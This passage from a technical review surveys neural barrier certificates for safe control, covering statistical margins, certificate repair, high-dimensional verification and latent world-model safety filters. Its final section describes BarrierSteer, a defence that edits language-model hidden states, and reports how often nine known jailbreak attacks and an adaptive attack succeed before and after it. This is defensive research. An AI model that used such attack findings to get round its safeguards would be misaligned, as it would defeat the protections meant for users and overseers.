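The network's error is also hard to measure, because sensors record positions and velocities, not the true dynamics. One version of the method estimates the dynamics from the change between successive measurements, so its bound is only as accurate as that estimate. The other version avoids the approximation but needs Lipschitz constants for the true disturbance, the learned disturbance, and both the real and predicted trajectories. Designers rarely know how sharply an unknown disturbance can vary. Its margins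 are also large. In one simulation with online learning, the robot stayed 1.1 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.16 m for the approximate version.

The flight tests used the approximate version with a 90 per cent target. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight in a wind of 7.6 m/s and had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. The drone broke this limit for 0.38 to 1.43 per cent of the flight time, depending on how the network was trained. With an adaptive filter from earlier work, it broke the limit for 53 per cent. With a robust filter that used no learning, it did so for 0.06 per cent, but stayed farther from the obstacles.

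### Testing smaller margins with e-values

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* starts with a margin large enough for every possible model error and tests whether a smaller one is enough. It tests the hypothesis that a candidate margin is too small using an e-value, a score whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A high score is therefore evidence that the candidate margin is large enough.

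In the paper's example, a margin is too small if the model error has at least a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it at every step. The score starts at 1. It rises by 5 per cent after each step where the error stays within the margin and falls by 45 per cent after each step where the error exceeds it. The margin passes when the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin. A margin that is too small has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever passing. This limit holds even if the data are not independent and the disturbances change over time.

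Passing the test shows only that the risk was low at some point during it. To use the smaller margin after the test, the controller needs known limits on how fast the risk can change with the state, the input and the distribution of disturbances. If conditions move too far from those of the test, the controller returns to the large margin. The designer must know in advance that the large margin covers every error and that some input can always satisfy the filter at that margin.

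Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of violating the barrier condition in the next step stays at or below a limit α₀ throughout the run. This covers all steps jointly, unlike the conformal bound, but it still allows a risk at each step, and these risks accumulate. The bound on the chance of leaving the certified set within T steps is

δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T − n₀),

where n₀ is the earliest step at which a smaller margin could pass. In one of the paper's settings, α₀ is 30 per cent and δ is 20 per cent, so the bound reaches 100 per cent five steps after n₀. Limiting the total to 5 per cent over 1,000 steps would require an α₀ of about 0.003 per cent if δ were 2 per cent. A margin would then need at least 128,000 steps without an exceedance to pass.

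The simulated results are much better than this bound suggests. In 200 runs of a robot in a maze, the least cautious version of the method cut the average margin by 48 per cent and the average time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The barrier condition failed in 7.4 per cent of steps, but the estimated risk never exceeded α₀. A method that controls only the average number of exceedances was equally fast, but the risk may have exceeded the limit at some point in 65.5 per cent of its runs. A robot that always kept the large margin would take about three seconds longer on average, but it would retain the guarantee without a time limit, which the faster version lacks.

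### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

If someone leaves a pallet in a robot's path, the unsafe set grows, though the model may still be correct. The old certificate can have B ≤ 0 at the pallet, and the controller may drive the robot into it. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the new obstacle and replace the certificate only inside it.

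The new function, B_new, must be positive on the obstacle, at most zero wherever the system can enter the box, and satisfy the barrier condition inside. The method first leaves the controller unchanged and adjusts only the last layer of an existing certificate network. With the other layers fixed, the conditions at each grid point are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can find those weights. Lipschitz margins extend the result from the grid to the whole box. If no solution exists, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box. As a last resort, it retrains both the certificate and the controller there.

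Two valid pieces can still fail to fit together. The system might leave the box in a state where the old B is positive, outside the set that the old certificate protects. Lv and colleagues therefore add a condition at the border. Suppose both pieces satisfy B(next) ≤ λB(now) with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, and let k > 0 be a scaling factor for the new piece. Then the crossings must satisfy

- on entering the box: k·B_new(next) ≤ λB(now);
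- on leaving it: B(next) ≤ λk·B_new(now).

If the value is at most zero before a crossing, it is also at most zero afterwards, so the induction continues across the border, again with no time limit. The method computes which states can cross and compares the largest possible left side of the inequality with the smallest possible right side.

For example, let λ = 0.5. If B can be as low as −2 just before entry and B_new as high as −0.5 just after, the entry condition is −0.5k ≤ −1, so k must be at least 2. If B_new can be as low as −1 just before exit and B as high as −1.5 just after, the exit condition is −1.5 ≤ −0.5k, so k can be at most 3. Any k from 2 to 3 joins the pieces. If B could be as high as −0.9 just after exit, no k would work and the test would reject the repair, although the system would still be safe because every value at the border is negative.

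The method requires the exact set of states that the obstacle makes unsafe, which a perception system must supply. The proof does not cover an obstacle that the sensors miss or locate incorrectly. The method also requires the system's dynamics and assumes that the obstacle does not move. The boxes around different obstacles must be far enough apart that the system cannot jump from one to another in a single step.

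Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four benchmark systems, and the repair succeeded every time. The table gives the times for the first three obstacles. Full retraining had a limit of two hours.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second | Repair, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
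| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

The paper reports that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining, but this average covers only the three cases where retraining worked, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. Retraining failed for every later obstacle. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original controller.

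For the mountain car and the pendulum, the repair failed when the box was 60 per cent of the default size, and at 140 per cent the method had to retrain inside the box. Later repairs were usually faster because they could start from an earlier repaired piece.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield that checks the controller's actions in every run. On B1 with one obstacle, the shield used 270 seconds of computation over 200 runs, so the 68-second repair takes less computation in total after about 50 runs. For an obstacle that soon disappears, the shield is the better choice. The system also needs a fallback during the repair. A car at 20 m/s covers more than a kilometre in 68 seconds, so it would have to stop and wait for its new certificate.

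## Certifying systems with many dimensions

Most neural certificates with a complete proof cover systems with two to six state variables. A legged robot can have 36, and a power grid has thousands. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six. At a million evaluations per second, checking every point takes a hundredth of a second for two variables, eleven and a half days for six, and more than 300 years for eight.

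### Three kinds of size

How much computation a proof takes depends on the number of state variables, the number of neurons and how complicated the dynamics are. A system can be large in one respect and small in the others.

Adding neurons makes exact verification harder, especially when the system has many state variables. With two state variables, each neuron in the first ReLU layer switches on or off along a line in the plane. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ conceivable on-off patterns, but 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, so an exact verifier has at most 2,081 cases to consider for that layer. With six state variables, the same layer can produce up to 83 million cases. This is why the large Darboux network, with two state variables, had so few boundary pieces, while a much smaller spacecraft network, with six, had more than 200,000.

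The dynamics can matter more than either number. Kranzlmüller and colleagues certified a nine-variable system in about one second, but needed 19 seconds for a two-variable system with an exponential term. A purely linear network certified a linear system with four variables, but never certified the exponential one within 10,000 training epochs. They also prove that, for a given number of pieces of the surface B = 0, the computation per training step grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. However, the number of pieces can itself grow exponentially.

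A high variable count can also be misleading. Ten unconnected pendulums have twenty state variables, but the proof for one pendulum covers them all. When Cao and colleagues removed duplicates, near-copies and unsuitable cases from the test problems in the literature, only seven of the 29 problems with five or more variables remained.

Better bounds greatly reduce the number of boxes a proof needs, but that number still grows steeply with dimension. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) builds networks whose second and third derivatives have known limits, so its verifier can check the condition g ≤ 0 on each box by approximating g with a polynomial and bounding the error. Suppose g is at most −0.01 everywhere, its derivatives are at most 1 in size, and each variable ranges from −1 to 1. In six dimensions, a proof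 that uses only the slope limit needs about 216 trillion equal boxes. A linear approximation with a limit on the second derivative needs 244 million, and a quadratic one with a limit on the third needs 262,144. In twelve dimensions, even the quadratic approximation needs about nine trillion.

### What has been proved, and what has only been tested

As of 2022, mixed-integer methods had verified certificate networks with at most 16 neurons, and SMT solvers had verified networks with at most 30. Verifiers now handle far larger networks, but the number of state variables they can handle for general dynamics has grown much less.

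The following parts explain the ideas behind three of the results in the table below. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) links several certificates in a sequence. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) restricts the dynamics so that a proof needs only a few corners of each box.

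| System | State variables | Certificate network (layers × neurons) | Method | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | Boundary pieces (SEEV) | Some input always keeps the system safe |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Five networks, each 2 × 30 | Certificate sequence | The system reaches its target safely |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 3 × 32 | Boundary pieces (2023 method) | Some input always keeps the system safe |
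| Eight-variable benchmark | 8 | 4 × 16 | Boundary pieces (SEEV) | Some input always keeps the system safe |
| Nine-variable benchmark | 9 | At most 10 neurons per layer | Set-based training | Safe for all time |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | Three branches, each 2 × 200 | Corner checks | Safe for all time at any permitted inflow, if monotone |
| Oscillator network | 13,659 | Three branches, each 2 × 200 | Corner checks | Safe for all time with the learned controller, if monotone |

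Yang and colleagues prove Lyapunov certificates for neural controllers in systems with up to eight dimensions. An assumption about the dynamics makes it possible to go from nine variables to a thousand.

Several results for larger systems are tests, including simulations of Li and colleagues' quadrotor, with 12 state variables, and Oh and colleagues' legged robot, with 36. *SCORE* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for a system with 500 variables. It searches for the worst states with a noisy gradient method, then applies extreme value theory to the largest sampled values to estimate how large the unsampled ones could be. The 500-variable system is linear, so solving a set of linear equations would give an exact Lyapunov function without any search. In the same test, neural methods paired with SMT solvers did not get past two variables within the ten-minute limit.

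### Monotone systems

A discrete-time system is monotone if raising a state variable or an input never lowers any state variable at the next step:

if x ≤ y and u ≤ v, then F(x, u) ≤ F(y, v),

where ≤ has to hold for every component. In the freeway model, for instance, extra cars on one stretch of road never leave another stretch emptier a moment later. Alavi and colleagues also require the unsafe set to be upper-closed, which means that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. "Some stretch has a density above 40" describes such a set.

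Under these two assumptions, every safe system has a monotone barrier function, one that never falls when a state variable rises. For a closed loop, the proof slightly modifies that of the converse theorem for discrete time. Let B = −1 at every state that lies at or below some reachable state, and B = +1 elsewhere. If x lies at or below a reachable state y, then F(x) lies at or below F(y), which is also reachable, so B stays at −1. No unsafe state lies at or below a reachable one, because the reachable state would then be unsafe too.

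The next step is to cover the state space with boxes. Let lo be the corner of a box where every variable is lowest, and hi the corner where every variable is highest. A monotone B is a barrier function if it passes these checks:

1. B(hi) ≤ 0 for each box that covers part of the initial set.
2. B(lo) > 0 for each box that covers part of the unsafe set.
3. For every box, if B(lo) ≤ 0, then B(F(hi)) ≤ 0.

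The third check covers the whole box. Take any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ 0. Since lo ≤ x, B(lo) is also at most zero, so the check gives B(F(hi)) ≤ 0. Since x ≤ hi, we have F(x) ≤ F(hi), and so B(F(x)) ≤ 0. A box in a thousand dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, but the check uses only two of them, lo and hi. If the system has disturbances, F(hi) is computed with their highest values.

For example, suppose that each of n variables moves to 0.9 times some weighted average of all of them. They start between 0 and 1, and the system is unsafe if any of them reaches 2. Let B be the largest variable minus 1.9. For the box from 0 to 2, hi is (2, …, 2) and the next state is (1.8, …, 1.8), where B = −0.1. One evaluation of F therefore settles the third check for any n. The unsafe set needs n boxes, one for each variable that could reach 2, and B is 0.1 at the lowest corner of each.

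The number of boxes can still be very large. For a traffic model with only two variables, the method needed 103,000. Alavi and colleagues reduce this number with a weaker condition, which requires B to be at most zero at a step only if it was at most zero at each of the previous K steps. With K = 100, four boxes were enough for the same model. The weaker condition helps when trajectories from the two corners approach each other over time, but it requires longer simulations. The thousand-variable traffic model used K = 50,000. The paper proves that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with n, assuming that the number of boxes does not grow with n.

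The largest example is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators with the layout of a European power grid model. Each oscillator has its own control input and a phase, which starts between 0 and π/16 and must not exceed π/8. Neighbouring oscillators pull each other's phases closer together. Training took 787 seconds on a laptop, with K = 2 and 13,666 samples. Every experiment in the paper uses exactly n + 3K + 1 samples. This is consistent with taking one corner from each of the n unsafe boxes and running three short simulations, so only about seven of the 13,666 samples would come from the dynamics.

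The oscillator result shows that the computation works at this scale, but the safety problem is easy. With zero inputs, nothing moves when all phases equal some value c, so by monotonicity, phases that start at or below c stay there. The largest phase minus π/8 is therefore a barrier function even without control. The traffic model has a similar barrier function. At a density of 10 on every stretch, the outflow from each is 7.55, slightly more than the highest permitted inflow of 7.5, so no density can rise above 10, and the limit is 40.

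The network architecture also gives training a better starting point, because one of its branches receives the largest state variable directly. Two other monotone architectures did not succeed within the 12-hour limit on either the traffic model or a population model with 2,000 variables. On smaller versions of the population model, a counterexample-guided tool and a Lipschitz-based method both succeeded with two variables but failed with three, while the new method succeeded with 100 variables in ten seconds. Neither of the older methods uses monotonicity.

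Few robots or vehicles are monotone. A car model whose state is speed and position, measured towards the wall, is monotone under constant full braking. It is no longer monotone if the controller brakes harder closer to the wall, because a position further forward then leads to a lower speed at the next step. In the version with a free input, Alavi and colleagues require the controller to be monotone as well, so its output can never fall when a state variable rises, which excludes ordinary negative feedback.

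The condition on the unsafe set excludes the task of avoiding a pillar in the middle of a room, since a robot can be safe on either side of it. It also excludes the task of keeping a satellite between a minimum and a maximum distance from its target.

Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the interactions that raise a variable from those that lower it. The larger system tracks upper and lower limits on the original state, which can move apart. For example, if a state rotates around the origin by ten degrees per step, it stays the same distance from the origin, but the gap between its limits grows by 16 per cent per step and more than quadruples in ten steps. A safety proof for the larger system can therefore fail even when the original system is safe.

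### Networks of weakly coupled parts

A platoon of 100 trucks has hundreds of state variables, but each truck may react only to the one ahead. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this structure to prove string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along the chain.

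Each part i gets its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which must satisfy

Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(now) + ψ‖dᵢ‖,

where the sum covers the part itself and its neighbours, and dᵢ is the outside disturbance. The coefficient γᵢⱼ limits how strongly part j affects part i. The coupling condition is that the coefficients for each part add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε > 0. Let M be the largest of all the Vᵢ, and let no disturbance exceed d. Then

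M(next) ≤ (1 − ε)M(now) + ψd,

so M eventually falls to about ψd/ε or below, however many parts there are.

Suppose a truck's own coefficient is 0.5 and the coefficient for the truck ahead is 0.4, for a sum of 0.9. If these limits are exact and the leader has a constant deviation, each truck's V settles at 0.8 times the value of the truck ahead, and after twenty trucks it has fallen to about 1 per cent of the leader's. If the coefficient for the truck ahead is 0.6 instead, each truck still recovers when the one ahead drives steadily, but V grows by a factor of 1.2 from truck to truck and is 38 times as large after twenty trucks. A separate stability proof for each truck would not reveal this growth.

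Zhou and colleagues train the coefficients along with the Lyapunov functions and rescale them so that the coupling condition always holds. A verifier then checks each inequality using only the variables of one part and its neighbours. Structurally equivalent parts can share a certificate. The researchers tested the resulting controllers in simulations of platoons, drone formations and small power grids.

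The proof applies to learned models of the parts, so each inequality needs a margin for model error. The method finds this margin by comparing the model with the real dynamics on a grid over a part's own state, its neighbours' states and the disturbance. For a truck with two state variables, one neighbour and one disturbance, the grid has five dimensions, or ten billion points at 100 per axis. The number of points therefore still grows exponentially, but with the number of neighbours rather than the length of the platoon.

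The coupling condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a stable system with strongly coupled parts can fail it. String stability alone doesn't rule out collisions. The designer also has to show that the largest deviation the bound allows is smaller than the gap between the trucks.

### Many identical agents

A fleet of identical robots can share one barrier function. Each robot evaluates its own copy on the relative positions and velocities of the neighbours within its sensing range. A graph neural network accepts any number of neighbours in any order, because it processes each one with the same small network and combines the results. Designers can train it on a few robots and use it for hundreds.

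This approach assumes that the robots have the same dynamics and that a robot outside the sensing range cannot cause a collision before it comes into view. It also assumes that the neighbours follow the same rule, which a human driver or a broken robot may not.

A barrier for pairs of robots does not guarantee safety in a larger group, because a robot approached from opposite sides by two others may be able to avoid either one but not both. A proof therefore has to cover every possible group of neighbours. With four state variables per robot, five neighbours give twenty relative variables, far more than any of the general-purpose proofs in the table cover. A simulation with a thousand robots tests how well the shared function generalises, but it does not replace that proof.

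### A sequence of certificates

Mandal and colleagues studied a spacecraft that must dock with another while staying below a speed limit that decreases as it gets closer. The model has four state variables and linear dynamics, and the controller has two layers of 20 neurons. The certificate V must meet the same conditions as Wang and colleagues' certificate, so V ≤ 1 marks the certified set and V falls by a fixed amount per step until the spacecraft reaches its target.

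Learning such a certificate directly succeeded in only one of 25 runs. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V by hand in the target and unsafe regions, so the network had to learn V only for the states in between. With a limit of 12 hours per run, this worked for starting positions up to 3 m from the target along each axis, but not for 4 m.

To enlarge the starting region, they trained a second controller and certificate whose target was the entire set that the first certificate covered. The spacecraft uses the second controller until it enters this set, then switches to the first. Each stage takes a finite number of steps, so the whole sequence does too. In less than six hours, five stages extended the starting region to 11 m, giving it more than 13 times the area that a single certificate covered.

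The sequence certifies a larger region, not a system with more state variables. Someone also has to choose the intermediate regions, and the paper leaves a general method for this to future work. The guarantee ends when the spacecraft reaches its target, so it does not ensure safety for all time. The required fall in V is only 0.0000001 per step, so the Lipschitz formula for model error allows almost no inaccuracy in the model.

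### Learning the largest safe set

Oh and colleagues approximate the barrier function B for the largest safe set. At each state x, B(x) equals the larger of ℓ(x) and the value of B at the next state under the best input and the worst disturbance. As before, ℓ is positive exactly on the unsafe states.

Storing B as a neural network takes far less memory than storing it as a grid of values. Training minimises the difference between the two sides of the equation at sampled states, or uses reinforcement learning, as Oh and colleagues did. This approach assumes that the network is close enough to the true function everywhere, including at states not sampled in training.

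A function that satisfies the equation exactly is safe to use but may be useless. For instance, any constant at least as large as the highest value of ℓ solves it, but classifies every state as unsafe. If the two sides of the equation differ by up to e, B can rise by e at each step, and after k steps the network may have underestimated the danger by (k + 1)e. With e = 0.001, a state where B = −1 is guaranteed safe for only 999 steps.

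With even a small training error, the guarantee therefore holds only for a limited time again. A designer can use the learned function as a candidate, shrink its certified set and pass it to a verifier, but the computation needed for verification grows with dimension in the same way.

### What complexity theory says

Mandal and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification of piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete. If a method could solve every case in polynomial time, then every problem in NP, including many scheduling and logic problems, could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

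The connection to logic is easy to see in a small construction. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Let the network have one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it computes

min(1, x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃)),

which takes one ReLU neuron. It adds up these values for all m clauses and subtracts min(x, 1 − x) for each input x, which takes one more neuron per input and is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The output can then reach m only if every clause is satisfied and every input is 0 or 1. Deciding whether the output of this network always stays below m therefore solves 3-SAT, even though the network has just one hidden layer.

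NP-hardness concerns only the hardest networks of a given size, and it does not establish how fast the computation needed for verification must grow. A designer needs to verify just one certificate and can train it to be easy to check. SEEV does this with a training penalty that reduces the number of boundary pieces. Wei and colleagues instead limit their networks' derivatives, accepting that the networks can then represent fewer functions.

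## Invariance arguments for learned world models, language models and open-ended AI

An invariance proof needs four conditions, all of which hold for the car driving at a wall. The state must contain everything that affects safety. The designer must know the dynamics, at least up to a bounded error. The unsafe set must have a definition that a program can evaluate, and the controls must be strong enough to keep the system out of that set.

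Researchers have recently applied barrier functions to language models and to robots that use cameras. In both cases the state is a list of numbers inside a neural network, and a classifier defines the unsafe set.

### Safety filters in a learned world model

Nobody has useful equations for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, but a world model learns a substitute from recordings. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from z and the robot's action.

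In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter on a learned world model. They labelled images showing spilled sweets and trained a classifier ℓ to be positive on the corresponding latent states. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate the barrier function B for the largest safe set, with latent states in place of physical ones and learned predictions in place of the dynamics. If the proposed action would make B too high at the predicted next state, the filter switches to a learned fallback.

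B gives an earlier warning than ℓ. In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recording that ended in failure, B became positive at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while ℓ became positive only at step 28, after they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with an exact solution for a simulated car. From 250 states where the exact controller stays safe, the latent filter kept the car safe in 240. A learned filter with access to the true state did so in 246.

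On a real robot, a controller trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four trials, only one sweet spilled. The filter also worked on bags of other colours, but it failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it intervened before the spill but did not prevent it. According to the paper, the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and B can all be wrong.

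Switching to a fallback can also stop the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead look for the safe action closest to the proposed one. This requires a B that can rank actions, but an ordinary classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed" with almost no signal in between. They therefore penalised steep changes in ℓ. They also trained B on actions from both the task controller and the fallback.

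In 60 trials with the bag, the unfiltered controller spilled sweets in 62 per cent and succeeded in the other 38 per cent. The switching filter prevented every spill but stalled in 62 per cent of trials, so it also succeeded in 38 per cent. The new filter prevented every spill and succeeded in 80 per cent, so it was more useful than the switching filter but no safer in these trials. Even if the trials were random draws, 60 without a spill would be compatible with a true spill rate of almost 5 per cent.

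### Dangers missing from the training data

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a world model for a simulated car whose training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When given actions that led into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The designer has no limit on the size of such errors, so cannot set a safety margin to cover them.

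Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and add any transition for which the predictions differ widely to the unsafe set. They tested this filter on a simulated robot pulling a block out of a stack, with 1,000 starting positions. Failures fell from 41 per cent without a filter to 30 per cent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 per cent with theirs. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 per cent.

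The disagreement threshold is set by conformal prediction, which limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by flagging a familiar transition as unfamiliar. Conformal prediction doesn't limit the share of new dangers that the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no examples of them.

A formal check on the latent model has the same weakness if its error bound comes from samples. *From Points to Sets* (2026) passes whole sets of states through an encoder to check barriers for clearance at a gate and the swing of a pendulum. It bounds the model's error along each barrier by the 99.5th percentile of measured errors. If errors exceeded the bound independently at each step, the bound for one barrier would have only about a 61 per cent chance of holding throughout 100 steps.

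The unsafe set can also change after training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify it with an image, and latent states similar enough to that image count as unsafe. The designer doesn't have to write a formula for the set, but a danger that the encoder does not represent cannot affect the similarity.

### When the latent state leaves something out

Some dangers do not show up in colour images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A safety filter using colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one using only a colour camera left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

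They then trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour images, so that the robot needed only the colour camera in operation. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and usually earlier than necessary. Their explanation is that the extra training helped the model learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating. The colour images still did not show when to lift it.

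In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. With only a colour camera, the model's estimated chance of a spill was below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Kim and colleagues then lowered the filter's threshold so that it would miss about 12 per cent of spills. With full bottles, the robot spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials both with and without a touch sensor. With empty bottles, it completed the harmless pouring motion in 30 of 50 trials with the touch sensor and 9 of 50 without it. Calibration can therefore control the rate of missed spills, but the filter then blocks most harmless motions if the robot cannot tell full bottles from empty ones.

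The encoder can also discard information that the camera does capture. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained a world model on a ball moving through a simulated maze with a block in it. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the two latent states in each pair were almost identical.

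They compared three filters and calibrated each to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions:

| Source of the filter's latent state | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted, all | Dangerous actions accepted, due to the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
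| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2 per cent target but still accepted 15 per cent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Walls accounted for most of the danger, so the average hid the higher error rate for the block. The statistical guarantee also covers only one action at a time, drawn from the random actions in the recordings, and a planner may choose different ones.

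With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of episodes ending in contact with a wall fell from 37 to 6 per cent, and the share ending in contact with the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent. These results come from a single simulated environment.

A blind spot can also be undetectable in operation. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system like the following:

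dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₂, B = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The encoder keeps only x₁, which starts at 0, and the controller always outputs u = 0. If x₂ starts at 0, B stays at −1 forever. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows to 1 in 4.6 seconds and the system becomes unsafe. In both cases, the latent state stays at 0 and the latent model dx₁/dt = u predicts it perfectly. No monitor that receives only the latent state and the input can distinguish the two cases.

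A latent certificate can still work if the hidden part has a limited effect on safety. Let b(z) be a barrier that satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model, and choose one reference state for each z, where the true B is at most b(z). Let D be the most by which B at any other reachable state with the same z exceeds B at the reference state. If the system starts with b(z) ≤ Lε/γ, then

true B ≤ Lε/γ + D

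at all later times, where ε is the largest error of the latent dynamics and L limits the slope of b. The first term is the familiar margin for model error. D covers what the encoder discards. If x₂ in the example always stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, then D would be 0.2 with x₂ = 0 as the reference. The designer would have to tighten the latent barrier by the whole sum and verify it again. Computing D requires the true state and a formula for safety, and latent filters are meant for tasks where designers have neither.

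### Barriers on a language model's hidden state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a hidden state, which is also a list of numbers. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which uses classifiers of hidden states as barrier functions and edits the hidden state when they indicate danger.

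To collect training data, Tran and colleagues attacked each model with nine known methods for eliciting harmful answers to 320 kinds of request. An automated classifier labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and they applied that label to the hidden state at every token in the answer, which produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model. They reasoned that a hidden state reflects the request and the answer so far, not only the current token. But an unsafe answer can open with a harmless sentence, and the tokens in that sentence are labelled unsafe too.

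Four small networks each learn a barrier from these labels. With the sign convention used here, the loss penalises any barrier that is above zero at a safe state, and adds a penalty at an unsafe state unless at least one barrier is clearly positive. The loss has no term for the barrier condition, so training does not account for how hidden states change from token to token. A smooth maximum combines the four barriers into a single B.

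For the dynamics, BarrierSteer assumes

dh/dt = u,

so the hidden state h changes at whatever rate the method chooses. The model's own change since the previous token, v = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, serves as the proposed input. If a learned barrier is positive at the current hidden state, the method chooses the u closest to v that satisfies ∇B·u ≤ −αB, which is

u = v − max(0, ∇B·v + αB) ∇B/‖∇B‖².

It then replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. This is an ordinary safety filter with no limits on the input u. The formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method, which runs an optimisation each time.

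Whether a correction makes the current token safe depends on the value of B at the previous token. Suppose B is linear and equals −0.2 at the previous token and 0.5 at the current one. With the default α = 0.01, the correction brings B to −0.2 − 0.01 × 0.5 = −0.205, which is safe. If B was instead 0.4 at the previous token, the corrected value is 0.395, which is still unsafe.

The table gives percentages for four open models before and after adding BarrierSteer. The first column is the average over the nine attacks. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

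| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The near-zero rates were measured on new harmful requests, but with the same nine attack methods used in training. The adaptive attack, which was not in the training data, succeeded against Gemma more than half the time. The same automated classifier labelled the training answers and judged the test answers, so its mistakes could go unnoticed in both.

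Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.7 points. The smallest model's mathematics score almost halved, and was just as low with a tenth of the default α. A much larger α of 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on that model to 2.7 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless requests and its MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

Barriers trained for different dangers can also be combined. On Qwen2-1.5B, a barrier for one of 14 risk categories reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8 per cent to an average of 4.7 per cent, and combining all 14 reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

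### What the BarrierSteer theorem covers

Under the theorem's local assumptions, a correction keeps a hidden state inside the learned set if it is already there. If the state is outside, the correction shrinks B by at least a factor of e^{−α}, which is 1 per cent at the default setting.

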